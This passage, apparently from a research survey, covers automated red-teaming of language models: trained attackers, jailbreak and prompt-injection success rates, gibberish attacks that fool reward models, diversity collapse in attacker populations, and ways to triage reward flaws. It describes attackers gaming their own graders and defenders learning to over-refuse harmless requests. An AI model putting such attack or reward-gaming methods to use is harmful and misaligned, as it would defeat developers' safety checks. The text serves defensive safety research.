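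These are rates per attempt, and an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt had an independent 3.77 per cent chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 15 attempts about 44 per cent of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because attempts at the same task are not independent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for such weaknesses, measured repeated attempts using a different set of attacks. Gray Swan estimated the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at 27.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 per cent against GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained with a scaled-up version of the same approach.

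A model can also become harder to attack by losing capabilities or refusing legitimate requests. OpenAI tested for this and found that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected. It attributes the gains to better resistance to attacks rather than to refusing legitimate requests.

Strong attackers made GPT-5.6 Sol much safer against the attacks they specialised in, but the gains did not clearly extend to jailbreaks, on which GPT-Red had trained less. In OpenAI's test with attackers that adapt over several turns of conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5.

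### Attackers exploit their own score

The reward used to train an attacker can also have flaws. In one of the direct-injection tasks, the developer's instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms, and a program checked the reply for them. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese. The program counted this as a violation, so the attacker won without getting the defender to do anything the developer would object to. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this.

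The same program scores the defender, so the attacker had also found a flaw in the defender's reward. The defender loses points for an ordinary answer in Chinese but can avoid the loss by refusing to write Chinese. Training on many such cases could teach the defender to refuse harmless requests, which would raise its measured robustness. OpenAI revised the grading of these tasks for the GPT-Red tests it published in August 2026, to remove ambiguity and make the grader harder to hack.

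Even a rare grading error becomes a problem when the attacker has many attempts. Suppose a grader wrongly marks one safe reply in a thousand as harmful, and a defender fails the test if any of its replies is marked harmful. A defender that gives 100 safe replies then has a 9.5 per cent chance of failing. An attacker that learns where the grader makes mistakes can make failure much more likely.

However, even a very strong attacker of this kind has no incentive to look for the opposite error, where the grader marks harmful conduct as safe, because finding it earns no reward.

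### Checking that an attack is valid

The validity check in GPT-Red's fourth step fixes a flaw in the attacker's reward. Without it, an attacker could win by changing something a real adversary couldn't reach, such as the format of a tool's results. OpenAI places each attack in a fixed position, and programs and language models check it against the rules for that task, which may limit the attack's length or require a particular format. When the attacker replaces an image the defender needs, the new image must still contain the facts the user's task requires. Otherwise the attacker could make the task impossible instead of misleading the defender.

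Jailbreak tasks needed two more filters. Here a judge uses a rubric to score how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker tries to raise this score and the defender tries to lower it. Let $x$ be the attack, $y$ the reply and $h(y)$ the rubric's score. With the filters, the attacker's reward is in effect

$$R_A(x,y) = v_1(x)\,v_2(x)\,h(y),$$

where each $v$ is 1 if the attack passes that filter and 0 if it does not.

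The first filter rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation. A translation of harmful instructions can be very close to the worst possible answer, so $h(y)$ is high, even though the reply adds little to what the person asking already had. The rubric measures how harmful the text is, but its designers care about how much harm the defender adds. The filter corrects this mismatch in the clearest cases, but it has to accept or reject each attack as a whole. Neither choice fits an attack that supplies half the content and asks for the rest.

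The second filter rejects attacks that don't look like plausible user conversations. This keeps the attacker from learning to produce strange text that real users are unlikely to send. But it also discards strange attacks that work, even though a determined person could send them.

Wallace and colleagues say they added both filters to prevent hacking. The filters only limit which attacks can earn points from the rubric, which makes them easy to add. They don't change the rubric, so any flaw in it that the defender can exploit remains.

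### Attacking the reward directly

To find bad conduct that the reward scores highly, the attacker must be trained on the reward's own score, as the gibberish attacker is. Zhang and colleagues train a language model that starts out writing fluent text, and a fixed rule replaces each token with another before the reward model scores the result. The attacker needs no access to the reward model's weights.

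The replacement rule makes every reply gibberish from the start, so the search begins with text that a language model almost never writes by itself. Earlier attackers such as Adv-RM write readable text, so they cannot find this kind of flaw.

The result held with more than one replacement rule and more than one reward model. Besides random scrambling, Zhang and colleagues had a model from one family write the tokens, then decoded the token numbers with another family's vocabulary. They also attacked a second reward model, built on Qwen instead of Llama.

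| Reward model | GPT-5's answers, mean score | Attack | Mean score | Responses that beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based | 17.48 | Random scrambling | 43.78 | 100% |
| Llama-based | 17.48 | Another model's vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Qwen-based | 8.12 | Random scrambling | 14.81 | 92.9% |
| Qwen-based | 8.12 | Another model's vocabulary | 16.86 | 97.9% |

The two reward models belong to the same series, so they may share a weakness that other models lack. A benchmark made of ordinary answers won't reveal such a weakness.

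The high scores can also depend on length. Zhang and colleagues scored truncated versions of the responses to the Llama-based model that used the borrowed vocabulary. The first 1,792 tokens scored about 7 points, well below GPT-5's average. Adding the last 256 tokens raised the score above 30. An attacker limited to shorter responses would have missed most of the effect.

### Would a policy in training ever write this?

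A policy that starts from fluent text would probably not reach this gibberish. The Llama-based reward model scores random tokens far below fluent answers, and the scrambled text averaged −18.15 before the attacker trained. A policy drifting towards nonsense would therefore probably lose reward long before it gained any, and training would push it back towards fluent text. The attacker avoided this problem because its replacement rule made it start with nonsense.

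The KL penalty is a further obstacle. Under this penalty, the best possible policy writes a reply with probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. It therefore prefers an exploit $y_e$ to an ordinary reply $y_o$ when

$$r(x,y_e) - r(x,y_o) > \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_o\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_e\mid x)}.$$

The left side is the exploit's gain in score, and the right side is the penalty for writing text to which the starting model assigns low probability.

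For the scrambled gibberish, the gain is about 26 points. If the starting model picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 128,000, the logarithm for a 2,048-token response would be about 24,000, and the gain would exceed the penalty only if $\beta$ were below about 0.001. This probably overestimates the logarithm, because the gibberish is repetitive and language models readily continue a repeated pattern. A policy trained with a very weak penalty might therefore gain from writing such text, but training could reinforce it only after the policy had written some.

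Another exploit might gain only 5 points on the same reward model, but the starting model writes it one thousandth as often as an ordinary reply. The logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so the gain exceeds the penalty whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.7. The exploit is also common enough to turn up during training. It is therefore more urgent to repair than the gibberish, even though the gibberish gains five times as many points.

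### Realistic or unconstrained attackers

A developer therefore has to choose how freely the attacker may write. Realistic attackers, which stay close to what users send or what the policy already writes, tend to find the flaws that training will reach first. Unconstrained attackers find more flaws, but many of them may never matter. Someone has to judge each failure and decide whether to repair it, so a long list of flaws that training is unlikely to reach can take effort away from those it will reach soon.

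Requiring attacks to be realistic also carries a risk, because the requirement depends on the developer's idea of what is plausible. A rule that planted text must look like normal web content might have excluded the fake chain of thought, which worked on GPT-5.1 about 95 per cent of the time. GPT-Red's design suggests a way to limit this risk. It restricts what the attacker may change but gives the attacker extensive information, including token probabilities that few real attackers would have. An outsider could still carry out the attacks, and the extra information makes the attacker much better at finding them.

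The case that matters most for a safety reward is a fluent, harmful reply that the reward scores highly. Neither GPT-Red nor the gibberish study covers it, because GPT-Red attacks policies and the gibberish attacker attacks a reward for general quality. A closer test would be to train an attacker to write such replies against a safety reward and have a separate judge confirm the harm.

Developers can also run an unconstrained search and then sort the results. For each exploit, they can divide the gain in score by the logarithm above to find the value of $\beta$ below which the gain exceeds the penalty. They can then repair the exploits with the highest values first. But this ranking uses the starting model's probabilities, and training changes how often the policy writes each kind of reply. An exploit that was too rare to matter at the start may become common, so developers would need to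 repeat the search on newer versions of the policy.

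## Combining attackers into a population that stays diverse

A strong attacker tends to repeat whatever has worked, so it can miss flaws that a weaker but different attacker would find. Suppose a safety reward has two flaws, A and B, and an attacker hits A in half of its tries and B once in 10,000. In 1,000 tries, its chance of finding B is $1-0.9999^{1000}$, or about 10 per cent. If half of those tries go to a second attacker that hits B once in 100, the chance of finding B rises above 99 per cent, since $0.99^{500}$ is less than 0.01, and the first attacker is still practically certain to find A. The first attacker alone would need about 50,000 tries to have the same chance of finding B.

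If the second attacker finds nothing else, its success rate is 1 per cent, and a developer who kept only the attacker with the highest rate would discard it. More generally, if attacker $i$ hits flaw $f$ in a share $p_{if}$ of its tries and makes $n_i$ tries, then

$$P(\text{someone finds } f) = 1-\prod_i (1-p_{if})^{n_i}.$$

Whether a population finds a rare flaw depends mostly on the attacker best at finding it, and hardly at all on the attackers' average skill. The formula treats hit rates as fixed, but training tends to raise the rates that are already high and lower the others.

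### How training narrows an attacker

*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example of a model trained to attack a fixed target. Questions about stealing made up 54.7 per cent of its attacks, and questions about killing made up another 23.1 per cent.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured how much variety the attacks lost over three training runs. The attacker was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. A classifier judged each attack, and the attacker received a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. After every second attacker update, the defender trained on the attacks that had beaten it.

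To measure diversity, a sentence encoder turned each attack into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar numbers. Let $d_b(u)$ be the average distance between the attacks on request $b$ after $u$ updates. Attack diversity retention is

$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)},$$

which is 1 if the attacks are as spread out as they were before training. After 24 updates it was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs. Meanwhile, the share of test requests on which the first attack beat the untrained defender rose from at most 4 per cent to 85, 58 and 77 per cent. Requests framed as fiction or as a hypothetical grew from 14 to 63 per cent of successful attacks.

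Two of the runs became more diverse before they narrowed, one reaching 1.66, so an early check would have missed the loss of diversity. Attacks also grew longer, and longer texts tend to score as more similar on this measure. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the final figures were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Length therefore explains part of the loss but not most of it.

In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) considered six possible causes of the reduction in diversity and ran the same training in three versions: the original, one with a frozen defender, and one with the attacker's learning rate halved.

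| Suspected cause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The defender learns to resist some attacks, so fewer kinds still work | Diversity also fell with a frozen defender |
| Some attacks work better than others from the start | Attacks resembling earlier successes succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often |
| A reward for success alone amplifies that difference | Successful attacks were less varied than attacks as a whole in all 72 updates of the earlier runs |
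| The sample of attacks used for training is unrepresentative | The sample was as varied as the full set |
| A few very large updates push the attacker into a corner | Diversity also fell in the version with only small updates |
| The measure reacts to something other than variety | Length accounted for part of the fall |

The second and third causes together are the most likely explanation, because even a small advantage can compound. Suppose two kinds of attack start out equally common and succeed 60 and 50 per cent of the time, and each round's attacks copy the successes of the round before. The ratio between them grows 1.2 times per round, so after 13 rounds the better kind makes up 91 per cent of all attacks, even though the other still works half the time. The gap was similar late in the original version, when attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62 per cent of the time and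 the rest 52 per cent.

Updating the defender and halving the learning rate both delayed the loss of diversity. Diversity retention first fell below 0.75 after 10 updates with the frozen defender, 16 in the original version and 19 at half the learning rate. By update 24 it was 0.52, 0.55 and 0.71 respectively. But the lower learning rate mostly made the attacker learn more slowly. When 40 to 50 per cent of attacks succeeded, diversity retention was 0.75 at half the learning rate, compared with 0.93 in the original version.

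Each version ran only once, and two of them already differed by 0.16 after two updates, before their settings had diverged, so the order in which they lost diversity is weak evidence. The fall in diversity across all three is clearer. Tava did not test rewarding variety as well as success, so the case against the success-only reward is based on correlations.

A measure based on wording did not detect the loss of diversity. It compared the three-word phrases in attacks on the same request, and the distance between attacks stayed within about 4 per cent of its starting value in every version. The attacks had shared few such phrases to begin with. Yet over the last four updates of the original version, 83 to 88 per cent of attacks began with the same four words.

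### Populations in games and robotics

Researchers who train game-playing programs met a related problem earlier. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always trains against the opponent's latest strategy moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating that strategy each time without becoming harder to beat. An attacker and defender that train only against each other's latest version can cycle in the same way.

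Policy-space response oracles, the method of *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), keep each player's old policies. Each player starts with one policy that acts at random. In every epoch, reinforcement learning trains a new policy to do as well as possible against a mixture of the opponent's policies so far. The new policy joins the set, simulated games fill in a table of how each policy does against each opponent, and a solver uses the table to choose the next mixture. Filling in the table takes more computation as it grows. With ten policies on each side it has 100 pairings, and an eleventh on each side adds 21 more.

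League training uses a population in a similar way. AlphaStar, a program that reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft, trained with a group of "exploiter" agents meant to find weaknesses in the main program.

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, tested whether several adversaries also help in robotics. They explain the idea with a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary blows wind at it from the side. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall over when the wind stops. A second adversary can exploit that lean by blowing from the south, so the robot has to learn to walk carefully when it faces both.

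The adversaries added disturbances to the movements of three simulated robots. Vinitsky and colleagues trained the robots in four ways: with no adversary, with one adversary, with a population from which they drew one adversary at random for each run, and with randomly varied mass and friction. They then tested the robots on eight combinations of mass and friction held out from training. A single adversary did not consistently make the robots more robust, and new adversaries could easily exploit robots trained this way. Training with a population made all three robots more robust. It worked about as well as randomly varying mass and friction, but that method requires a designer to know in advance what to vary.

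The training did not reward these adversaries for being different. They differed only because they started from different random weights and trained on different random samples. Language-model attackers may not become diverse this way, because they usually start as copies of one pretrained model and so have much less to set them apart.

### The Red Team Game

Ma and colleagues extended the use of populations to language models with the Red Team Game. An attacker and a defender converse over several turns, so an attacker that loses the first exchange can still win a later one. The game has two levels. Each move is a single token at the lower level and a complete message at the upper level.

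Ma and colleagues' solver keeps a population of policies, each standing in for a human expert with a particular background and style of attack. As in policy-space response oracles, it uses the policies' results against one another to compute a strong mixture of them. Ma and colleagues add a diversity measure at this stage to keep the attackers from settling on one strategy. It is sensible to judge diversity by results, because two attackers that beat exactly the same defenders add little to each other, however different their wording.

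They also report that the game has the shape of a spinning top. In such games, players of middling skill have many strategies that beat one another in cycles, while the best players have few. An attacker of middling skill can therefore beat some defenders and fail against others, so they argue for using a population. This argument is weaker for attackers near the top, where a few strategies may be enough.

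### Four attackers against four defenders

Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, give the most detailed evidence on what a population adds. Working at Amazon Web Services, they developed Peer-Relative Policy Optimization, which trains four attackers and four defenders together. All eight are small sets of additional weights on one frozen language model. The main experiments are about code security. Attackers write patches that hide a weakness, and defenders review them. One round goes as follows:

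1. The system picks a real application, a development task and a known class of security weakness. In 30 per cent of rounds it asks for a harmless edit instead.
2. Two of the attackers each write a patch for exactly this assignment.
3. A program applies the patch, builds the application, runs its tests and tries a real exploit in an isolated container.
4. All four defenders, frozen for now, review each patch and state how confident they are that it is vulnerable or harmless.
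5. Training compares the two attackers' rewards and updates both.
6. Two defenders review a stored patch, and training compares and updates them in the same way.

The attacker's reward is

$$R = F\,(1-q),$$

where $q$ is the defenders' average confidence in the correct answer. $F$ is 1 if the patch works and the exploit succeeds, or, for a harmless edit, if the patch works and no exploit succeeds. Otherwise $F$ is 0. An attacker therefore earns points for a hidden weakness that the defenders miss and also for a harmless edit that they wrongly flag. The second kind of point sends the attackers after defenders that are too strict.

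Running the exploit stops attackers from earning points for code that only looks dangerous. Pahwa and colleagues compared the exploit results with those of a static analyser, which inspects code without running it. The analyser flagged 35 of 191 patches on which no exploit worked. If it had supplied the reward, attackers could have earned points for such patches.

Each attacker's credit depends on how its peers did:

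$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k\neq i} R_k,$$

where $m$ is the number of attackers given the same assignment, normally two. Suppose the defenders' average confidence in the right answer is 0.68 for one attacker's patch and 0.32 for the other's. The rewards are 0.32 and 0.68, so the first attacker's credit is −0.36 and the second's is +0.36. Both faced the same application, task and defenders, so an easy assignment can't make either look good. With the usual average over mixed assignments, it could.

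Every 50 rounds, the system removes the least fit member of each population. Fitness combines results against opponents with a bonus for differing from the most similar peer, judged on six features of how the patch hides its weakness. The replacement is either a slightly altered copy of one survivor or a blend of two. The bonus affects which members survive but not the reward for a patch, so an attacker can't increase its reward just by writing an unusual patch.

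### What the population added

Pahwa and colleagues also trained attackers and defenders on jailbreaks. The attackers rewrite harmful requests, and the defenders are guards that block or allow each prompt before it reaches a frozen target model. A classifier labels the target's replies as harmful or harmless during training, and WildGuard does so in the final test. The table compares defenders from both experiments, each tested alone. Balanced accuracy averages the share of vulnerable patches flagged and the share of harmless ones cleared, so guessing scores 50.

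| Training method | Balanced accuracy, four unseen applications (%) | Jailbreak success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples only | 59.3 | 9.2 |
| One attacker and one defender | 61.4 | 8.2 |
| Four of each, usual average | 62.5 | 5.9 |
| Four of each, two tries by one attacker | 62.4 | 6.1 |
| Four of each, comparison with peers | 64.8 | 4.6 |

The last four methods had the same training budget, which was 2,000 patches in the code experiment. For code, moving from one pair to two populations added 1.1 points, and comparing peers added another 2.3. For jailbreaks, moving to populations made a larger difference than comparing peers. Of the jailbreak test items, 36.0 per cent succeeded with no guard and 8.9 per cent with the released WildGuard model as the guard.

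Much of the benefit of comparing peers seems to come from seeing more assignments. If one attacker makes both tries, each attacker sees 250 different assignments instead of 500. With double the budget, that method's attackers also saw 500, and its accuracy rose to 64.4 per cent, close to the full method's 64.8.

The population also needed pressure to stay diverse. Without evictions and the diversity bonus, accuracy fell to 63.6 per cent, and the patches varied on 3.2 of the six features instead of 5.4. Five of twelve runs collapsed into a trivial or single strategy, compared with one of twelve when both were in place. The method of making replacements mattered little, since plain copies of a survivor gave 64.5 per cent accuracy. Unlike the adversaries in the robot experiments, four attackers that start as copies apparently become alike again unless something keeps them apart.

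The attackers also had to keep learning. Defenders trained against frozen attackers reached only 60.8 per cent. In the jailbreak experiment, the final attackers got past the guard that had trained alongside them 9.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.6 per cent for a guard trained against frozen attackers and 27.8 per cent for WildGuard.

The better guards refused harmless prompts only slightly more often. On 250 harmless prompts with alarming wording, the refusal rate was 3.8 per cent with the full method, 3.7 per cent with one pair and 2.1 per cent with no guard. But the jailbreak attackers were not rewarded for provoking wrongful refusals, because their reward required a harmful reply. The harmless prompts came from a fixed collection of 400, chosen to resemble jailbreaks. When Pahwa and colleagues used plainly harmless prompts instead, over-refusal rose as the guard caught more harmful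 prompts.

A safety reward scores replies, so a guard that blocks prompts is not quite the same thing. But these guards also learned to judge whether the target's reply was harmful and whether it was a refusal. Attackers received more reward when the guards judged wrongly, which is close to searching for reward flaws. The full method improved detection of harmful replies only slightly, scoring 76.8 on a standard measure, compared with 75.1 for the guard trained on labelled examples. The attackers could influence the replies only through their prompts, and the labels came from a classifier that also misjudged some cases.

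### Keeping the best attack of each kind

Another way to preserve variety is to decide in advance which differences between attacks matter. Quality-diversity search uses such differences to divide the possible solutions into cells, and keeps the best solution found in each. In MAP-Elites, a widely used version, the cells form a grid. An attack that is weaker than the best one overall is still kept if it is the best found in its cell.

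*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) applied this to attack prompts, using a grid that crosses risk categories, such as cybercrime, with attack styles, such as role play. As *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes, the search takes a stored prompt from one cell and picks a second cell as the goal. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell, and the target model answers it. A judge compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already stored in that cell, and the search keeps the better prompt. This works because a prompt that succeeds in one cell often needs only small changes to succeed in another.

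Rainbow Teaming stores prompts but doesn't train the model that writes them. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) trains several specialised attackers. Each attacker is given a risk category and a style, and is rewarded both for harm and for producing the kind of attack requested. The method also stores its training data in a grid, so that the most successful kind of attack can't crowd out the rest. Compared with earlier ways of training attackers, it covered 27.63 per cent more of the grid and raised the combined quality of the stored attacks by 25.97 per cent.

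The grid only preserves differences that its designer thought of, and an attacker can fill many cells with variations on one trick. *T-MAP* (2026), which attacks AI agents that use tools, warns that coverage of the grid is not a definitive measure of diversity, and compares the attacks' actions, wording and meaning separately. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts into species by how compatible their texts are, instead of using a grid. This removes the need to choose categories in advance, but prompts with different texts can still use the same strategy, as Tava's results show.

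Keeping more attacks doesn't guarantee diversity either. *RainbowPlus* (2025) stores several prompts per cell and produced 10,418 different prompts against one model, compared with 100 from the older method. If most of them exploit the same few weaknesses, the extra prompts mostly give the developer more to read without revealing new flaws. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) labels each cell with its attack strategy, which at least helps defenders sort the attacks they find.

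All of these systems attack models with prompts. For a safety reward, a more useful grid would have the kind of harm on one axis and the feature that causes the reward to give a wrong score on the other, such as a refusal phrase, the length or layout of a reply, a change of language, or harmful content spread over several replies. Each cell would keep the reply with the largest gap between the reward's score and a separate judge's score. The search would then continue in the other cells even after it found a large gap in one.

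### How many attackers to use

More attackers bring more variety, but each gets a smaller share of the tries. Suppose a developer has $n$ tries to divide equally among $k$ attackers and wants a 95 per cent chance of finding any flaw that at least one of them hits at rate $p$. That attacker needs about $3/p$ tries, since $(1-p)^{3/p}\approx e^{-3}\approx 0.05$. The population can therefore have at most

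$$k \approx \frac{np}{3}$$

members. With 1,000 tries and a rate of one in 100, that is three attackers. With 10,000 tries it is 33. Dividing the training budget also makes each attacker weaker, which lowers $p$, so the best number is probably smaller than this. Vinitsky and colleagues expected diminishing returns from larger populations for the same reason.

Experiments offer little further guidance on how many attackers to use. Pahwa and colleagues used four attackers and four defenders in every experiment. They also tested giving each assignment to four attackers instead of two, which doubled the number of patches to test per assignment but raised accuracy on the application used in training only from 87.0 to 87.4 per cent. Four attackers is a reasonable place to start, but nobody has shown that it is the best number for a safety reward.

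### Counting flaws to decide when to add an attacker

The best measure of a population's diversity is the number of different flaws it finds. Two exploits count as one flaw if the same repair would remove both. A hundred differently worded replies that open with an apology and then give harmful instructions count as one flaw. A population that also finds a second flaw is more diverse than one that finds only this flaw, even if its texts look more alike.

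The developer can then check what each attacker finds that no other does. Pahwa and colleagues made a similar count when they collected places in an application where a weakness could be hidden. Their three search methods confirmed 24, 38 and 41 places, but only 60 of these 103 were distinct. The first method was the only source of 2 places, the second of 9 and the third of 16. Although the second and third methods had similar totals, dropping the third would lose nearly twice as many places as dropping the second, and dropping the first would lose very few.

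Overlap also gives a rough idea of how many flaws remain undiscovered. If one attacker finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 10 are common to both, they have found 25 between them. A standard estimate of the total is $20\times 15/10=30$, which leaves five undiscovered. But this estimate assumes that the attackers search independently. Attackers that started as copies of one model tend to find the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low and the search look more complete than it is.

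A new attacker is worth adding when the current ones seem to miss the same flaws. The clearest sign is that a user's complaint or an outside test reveals a flaw after the population has stopped finding any. Another is a type of attack that the current attackers can hardly write, such as the convincing harmless prompts that AdvGame's Llama attacker probably produced too rarely.

A new attacker should differ from the existing ones in its starting model, target or the score it trains on, because another copy with the same goal will probably end up finding the same attacks. If it finds only known flaws after using a fair share of the budget, the developer can replace it. Its successful attacks are still worth keeping, since a later repair may bring back an old flaw.

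## Deciding whether the fault lies in the reward

A population of attackers may return thousands of successful attacks, but a success only shows that something went wrong. The reward may have scored a bad reply too high. The policy may have written a reply that the reward would have marked down, or the judge may have called a harmless reply harmful. A developer can sort the attacks in six steps:

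1. Save each prompt, the full reply, and the reward's score with all its components.
2. Obtain a contrasting reply to the same prompt, safe if the first was harmful, and score that too.
3. Have a judge that played no part in the reward decide whether the conduct was unsafe, and have people check what it flags.
4. Place each case in the table below.
5. Group the reward flaws by cause.
6. Set aside the cases on which reviewers disagree until someone has decided what the rules should be.

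| | Reward scores it high | Reward scores it low |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe conduct** | Reward flaw. Repair the reward, then retrain the policy if it writes such replies. | The reward is right. If the policy wrote the reply, train it on more prompts of this kind. |
| **Safe conduct** | The reward is right. If the attack counted as a success, correct the attacker's score. | Reward flaw. Repair the reward, because training on it discourages good replies. |

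A score is "high" or "low" relative to the score of the other reply to the same prompt. If a harmful reply scores 3 and a refusal scores 8, the reward ranks them correctly, even if 3 would be a high score for another prompt. If the harmful reply scores −1 and the refusal −4, the reward has a flaw, although both scores are low. Liang and colleagues use a similar sorting in ARES to decide whether to retrain the reward model, the policy or both.

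Bad conduct that earns nothing belongs in the upper right cell. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests AI agents on repair tasks, separates such cases from successful exploits. A judge model gives each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Runs that score 0.3 or above count as attempts, such as looking for solution files, and runs that score 0.85 or above count as exploits. An exploit counts as successful only if the agent also received the award, and only successful exploits are evidence of a reward flaw.

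Developers can easily overlook safe replies that get low rewards, such as a persuasive reply that AlphaAlign's phrase search misses, because attackers that earn points only for harm won't reveal them. To find such replies, a developer can check which of the judge's top-rated replies got the lowest rewards.

The attacks that count as failures need sorting too. When the same guard supplies the reward and decides who wins, as in Self-RedTeam, some of these attacks may have produced harmful replies that the guard judged safe. To find such replies, the developer has to give the separate judge a sample of the failed attacks.

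### Measuring the reward from the outside

Outsiders usually can't score a reply with the reward used to train a released model, because the developer hasn't published that reward. In *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Xie, Gao and colleagues estimate the reward from the model's behaviour. They argue that flaws in the reward, which they call misspecifications, are the main reason jailbreaks work.

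To estimate the reward, they take the formula given earlier for the best possible policy under a KL penalty and solve it for $r$:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels when one reply's reward is subtracted from another's. Leaving out the factor $\beta$ gives the reward gap, or ReGap:

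$$\Delta(x,y^+,y^-)=\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

The first term measures how much training raised the probability of the harmless reply $y^+$, and the second measures the same for the harmful reply $y^-$. Xie and colleagues treat a value near or below zero as a sign of misspecification.

Suppose training raises the probability of a refusal from 0.01 to 0.5 and lowers the probability of a harmful reply from 0.1 to 0.001. ReGap is then $\log 50-\log 0.01$, or about 8.5. An attacker then adds text to the request that leaves the starting model's probabilities unchanged but changes the trained model's to 0.02 for the refusal and 0.3 for the harmful reply. ReGap falls to $\log 2-\log 3$, or about −0.4, which flags the prompt.

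Xie and colleagues tested ReGap on five models with a planted backdoor, a piece of text that makes the model behave harmfully when added to a request. ReGap was negative for about 20 per cent of requests with no added text, about 40 per cent with another model's backdoor text and nearly 99 per cent with the model's own. The last figure is less impressive than it looks because the model itself had produced the harmful replies used in the comparison, with the backdoor text present, and so was likely to give them a high probability. ReGap also appears to raise false alarms, given the 20 per cent of requests for which it was negative without any added text.

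They then built ReMiss, which trains a language model to add readable text that makes ReGap as low as possible. The table compares ReMiss with AdvPrompter, an earlier attacker of the same type, by the percentage of test requests on which at least one of ten attacks succeeded.

| Target model | ReMiss | AdvPrompter |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100.0 | 96.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | 98.1 | 87.5 |
| Vicuna-13B | 94.2 | 67.5 |
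| Llama 2 7B | 10.6 | 7.7 |

These figures count any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success, so some of the successes may be harmless. ReMiss also did better when language models judged the replies. On Vicuna-13B, ReGap correctly ranked a random successful attack against a random failed one 97 per cent of the time. The usual measure, which is the probability of a particular harmful reply, did so 82 per cent of the time.

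### Was the reward wrong, or did training not generalise?

ReGap therefore predicts jailbreaks well, but that doesn't show that the training reward was wrong. The formula assigns an implicit reward to any model, however badly it was trained. If the policy fails on a prompt, its implicit reward will often look wrong on that prompt, even if the training reward would have ranked the replies correctly.

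*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how a model can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game-playing agent that earns reward only for collecting a coin. During training, reaching the coin also means reaching the end of the level, and the agent learns to go to the end. When the coin is elsewhere, the agent misses it, although the reward still scores each run correctly. Similarly, a policy trained to refuse harmful requests in English might comply in another language, even if the reward would give those replies low scores. ReGap could be negative for the second language, but repairing the reward would not help.

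The same training data can produce an implicit reward that is wrong where an ordinary reward model is right. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward model from the same six language models, using the same preference pairs and loss. When they paraphrased or translated the replies, the ordinary reward models usually ranked them more accurately. The implicit ones relied more on specific wording. The preference pairs concerned general quality, so the size of the difference may not carry over to jailbreaks, but the result is a reason not to treat ReGap as a measure of the training reward.

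Llama 2 shows the opposite mismatch. Its ReGap stayed positive on every test prompt, yet some attacks succeeded. Suppose that on an attacked prompt the starting model gives the harmful reply a probability of 0.5 and a refusal 0.001, and training changes these to 0.4 and 0.01. ReGap is about 2.5, so the implicit reward is higher for the refusal, but the policy is still 40 times as likely to write the harmful reply. In such a case the reward ranks the two replies correctly, but training hasn't gone far enough.

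A developer with access to the training reward can skip the estimate and score both replies directly. If the scores suggest that the fault lies in the policy, the developer can check this by training on similar prompts with the reward unchanged. If a separate judge then finds fewer harmful replies to new prompts of that kind, the reward was good enough. If the score rises but the harm remains, the developer should re-examine the reward. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly recommends that reports of reward hacking check whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed.

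A jailbreak is therefore a good reason to check the training reward for flaws, but the check may find none. A jailbreak would always reveal a flaw in the reward if "reward" meant whatever the trained policy implicitly favours, but a developer can't repair that reward separately from the policy.

### How many flagged cases are real

Suppose a population makes 10,000 attacks, of which 100 expose a real flaw in the reward. The judge catches 96 per cent of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It returns

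$$0.96\times 100+0.02\times 9{,}900=96+198=294$$

cases, of which about a third are real. More generally, if a share $\rho$ of attacks is real and the judge flags a share $t$ of the real cases and a share $f$ of the others, the share of flagged cases that are real is

$$\frac{t\rho}{t\rho+f(1-\rho)}.$$

People therefore need to review all 294 flagged cases to identify the 96 real ones, or about three cases for each real one. If the developer repaired the reward using every flagged case without review, two-thirds of the corrections would be mistaken.

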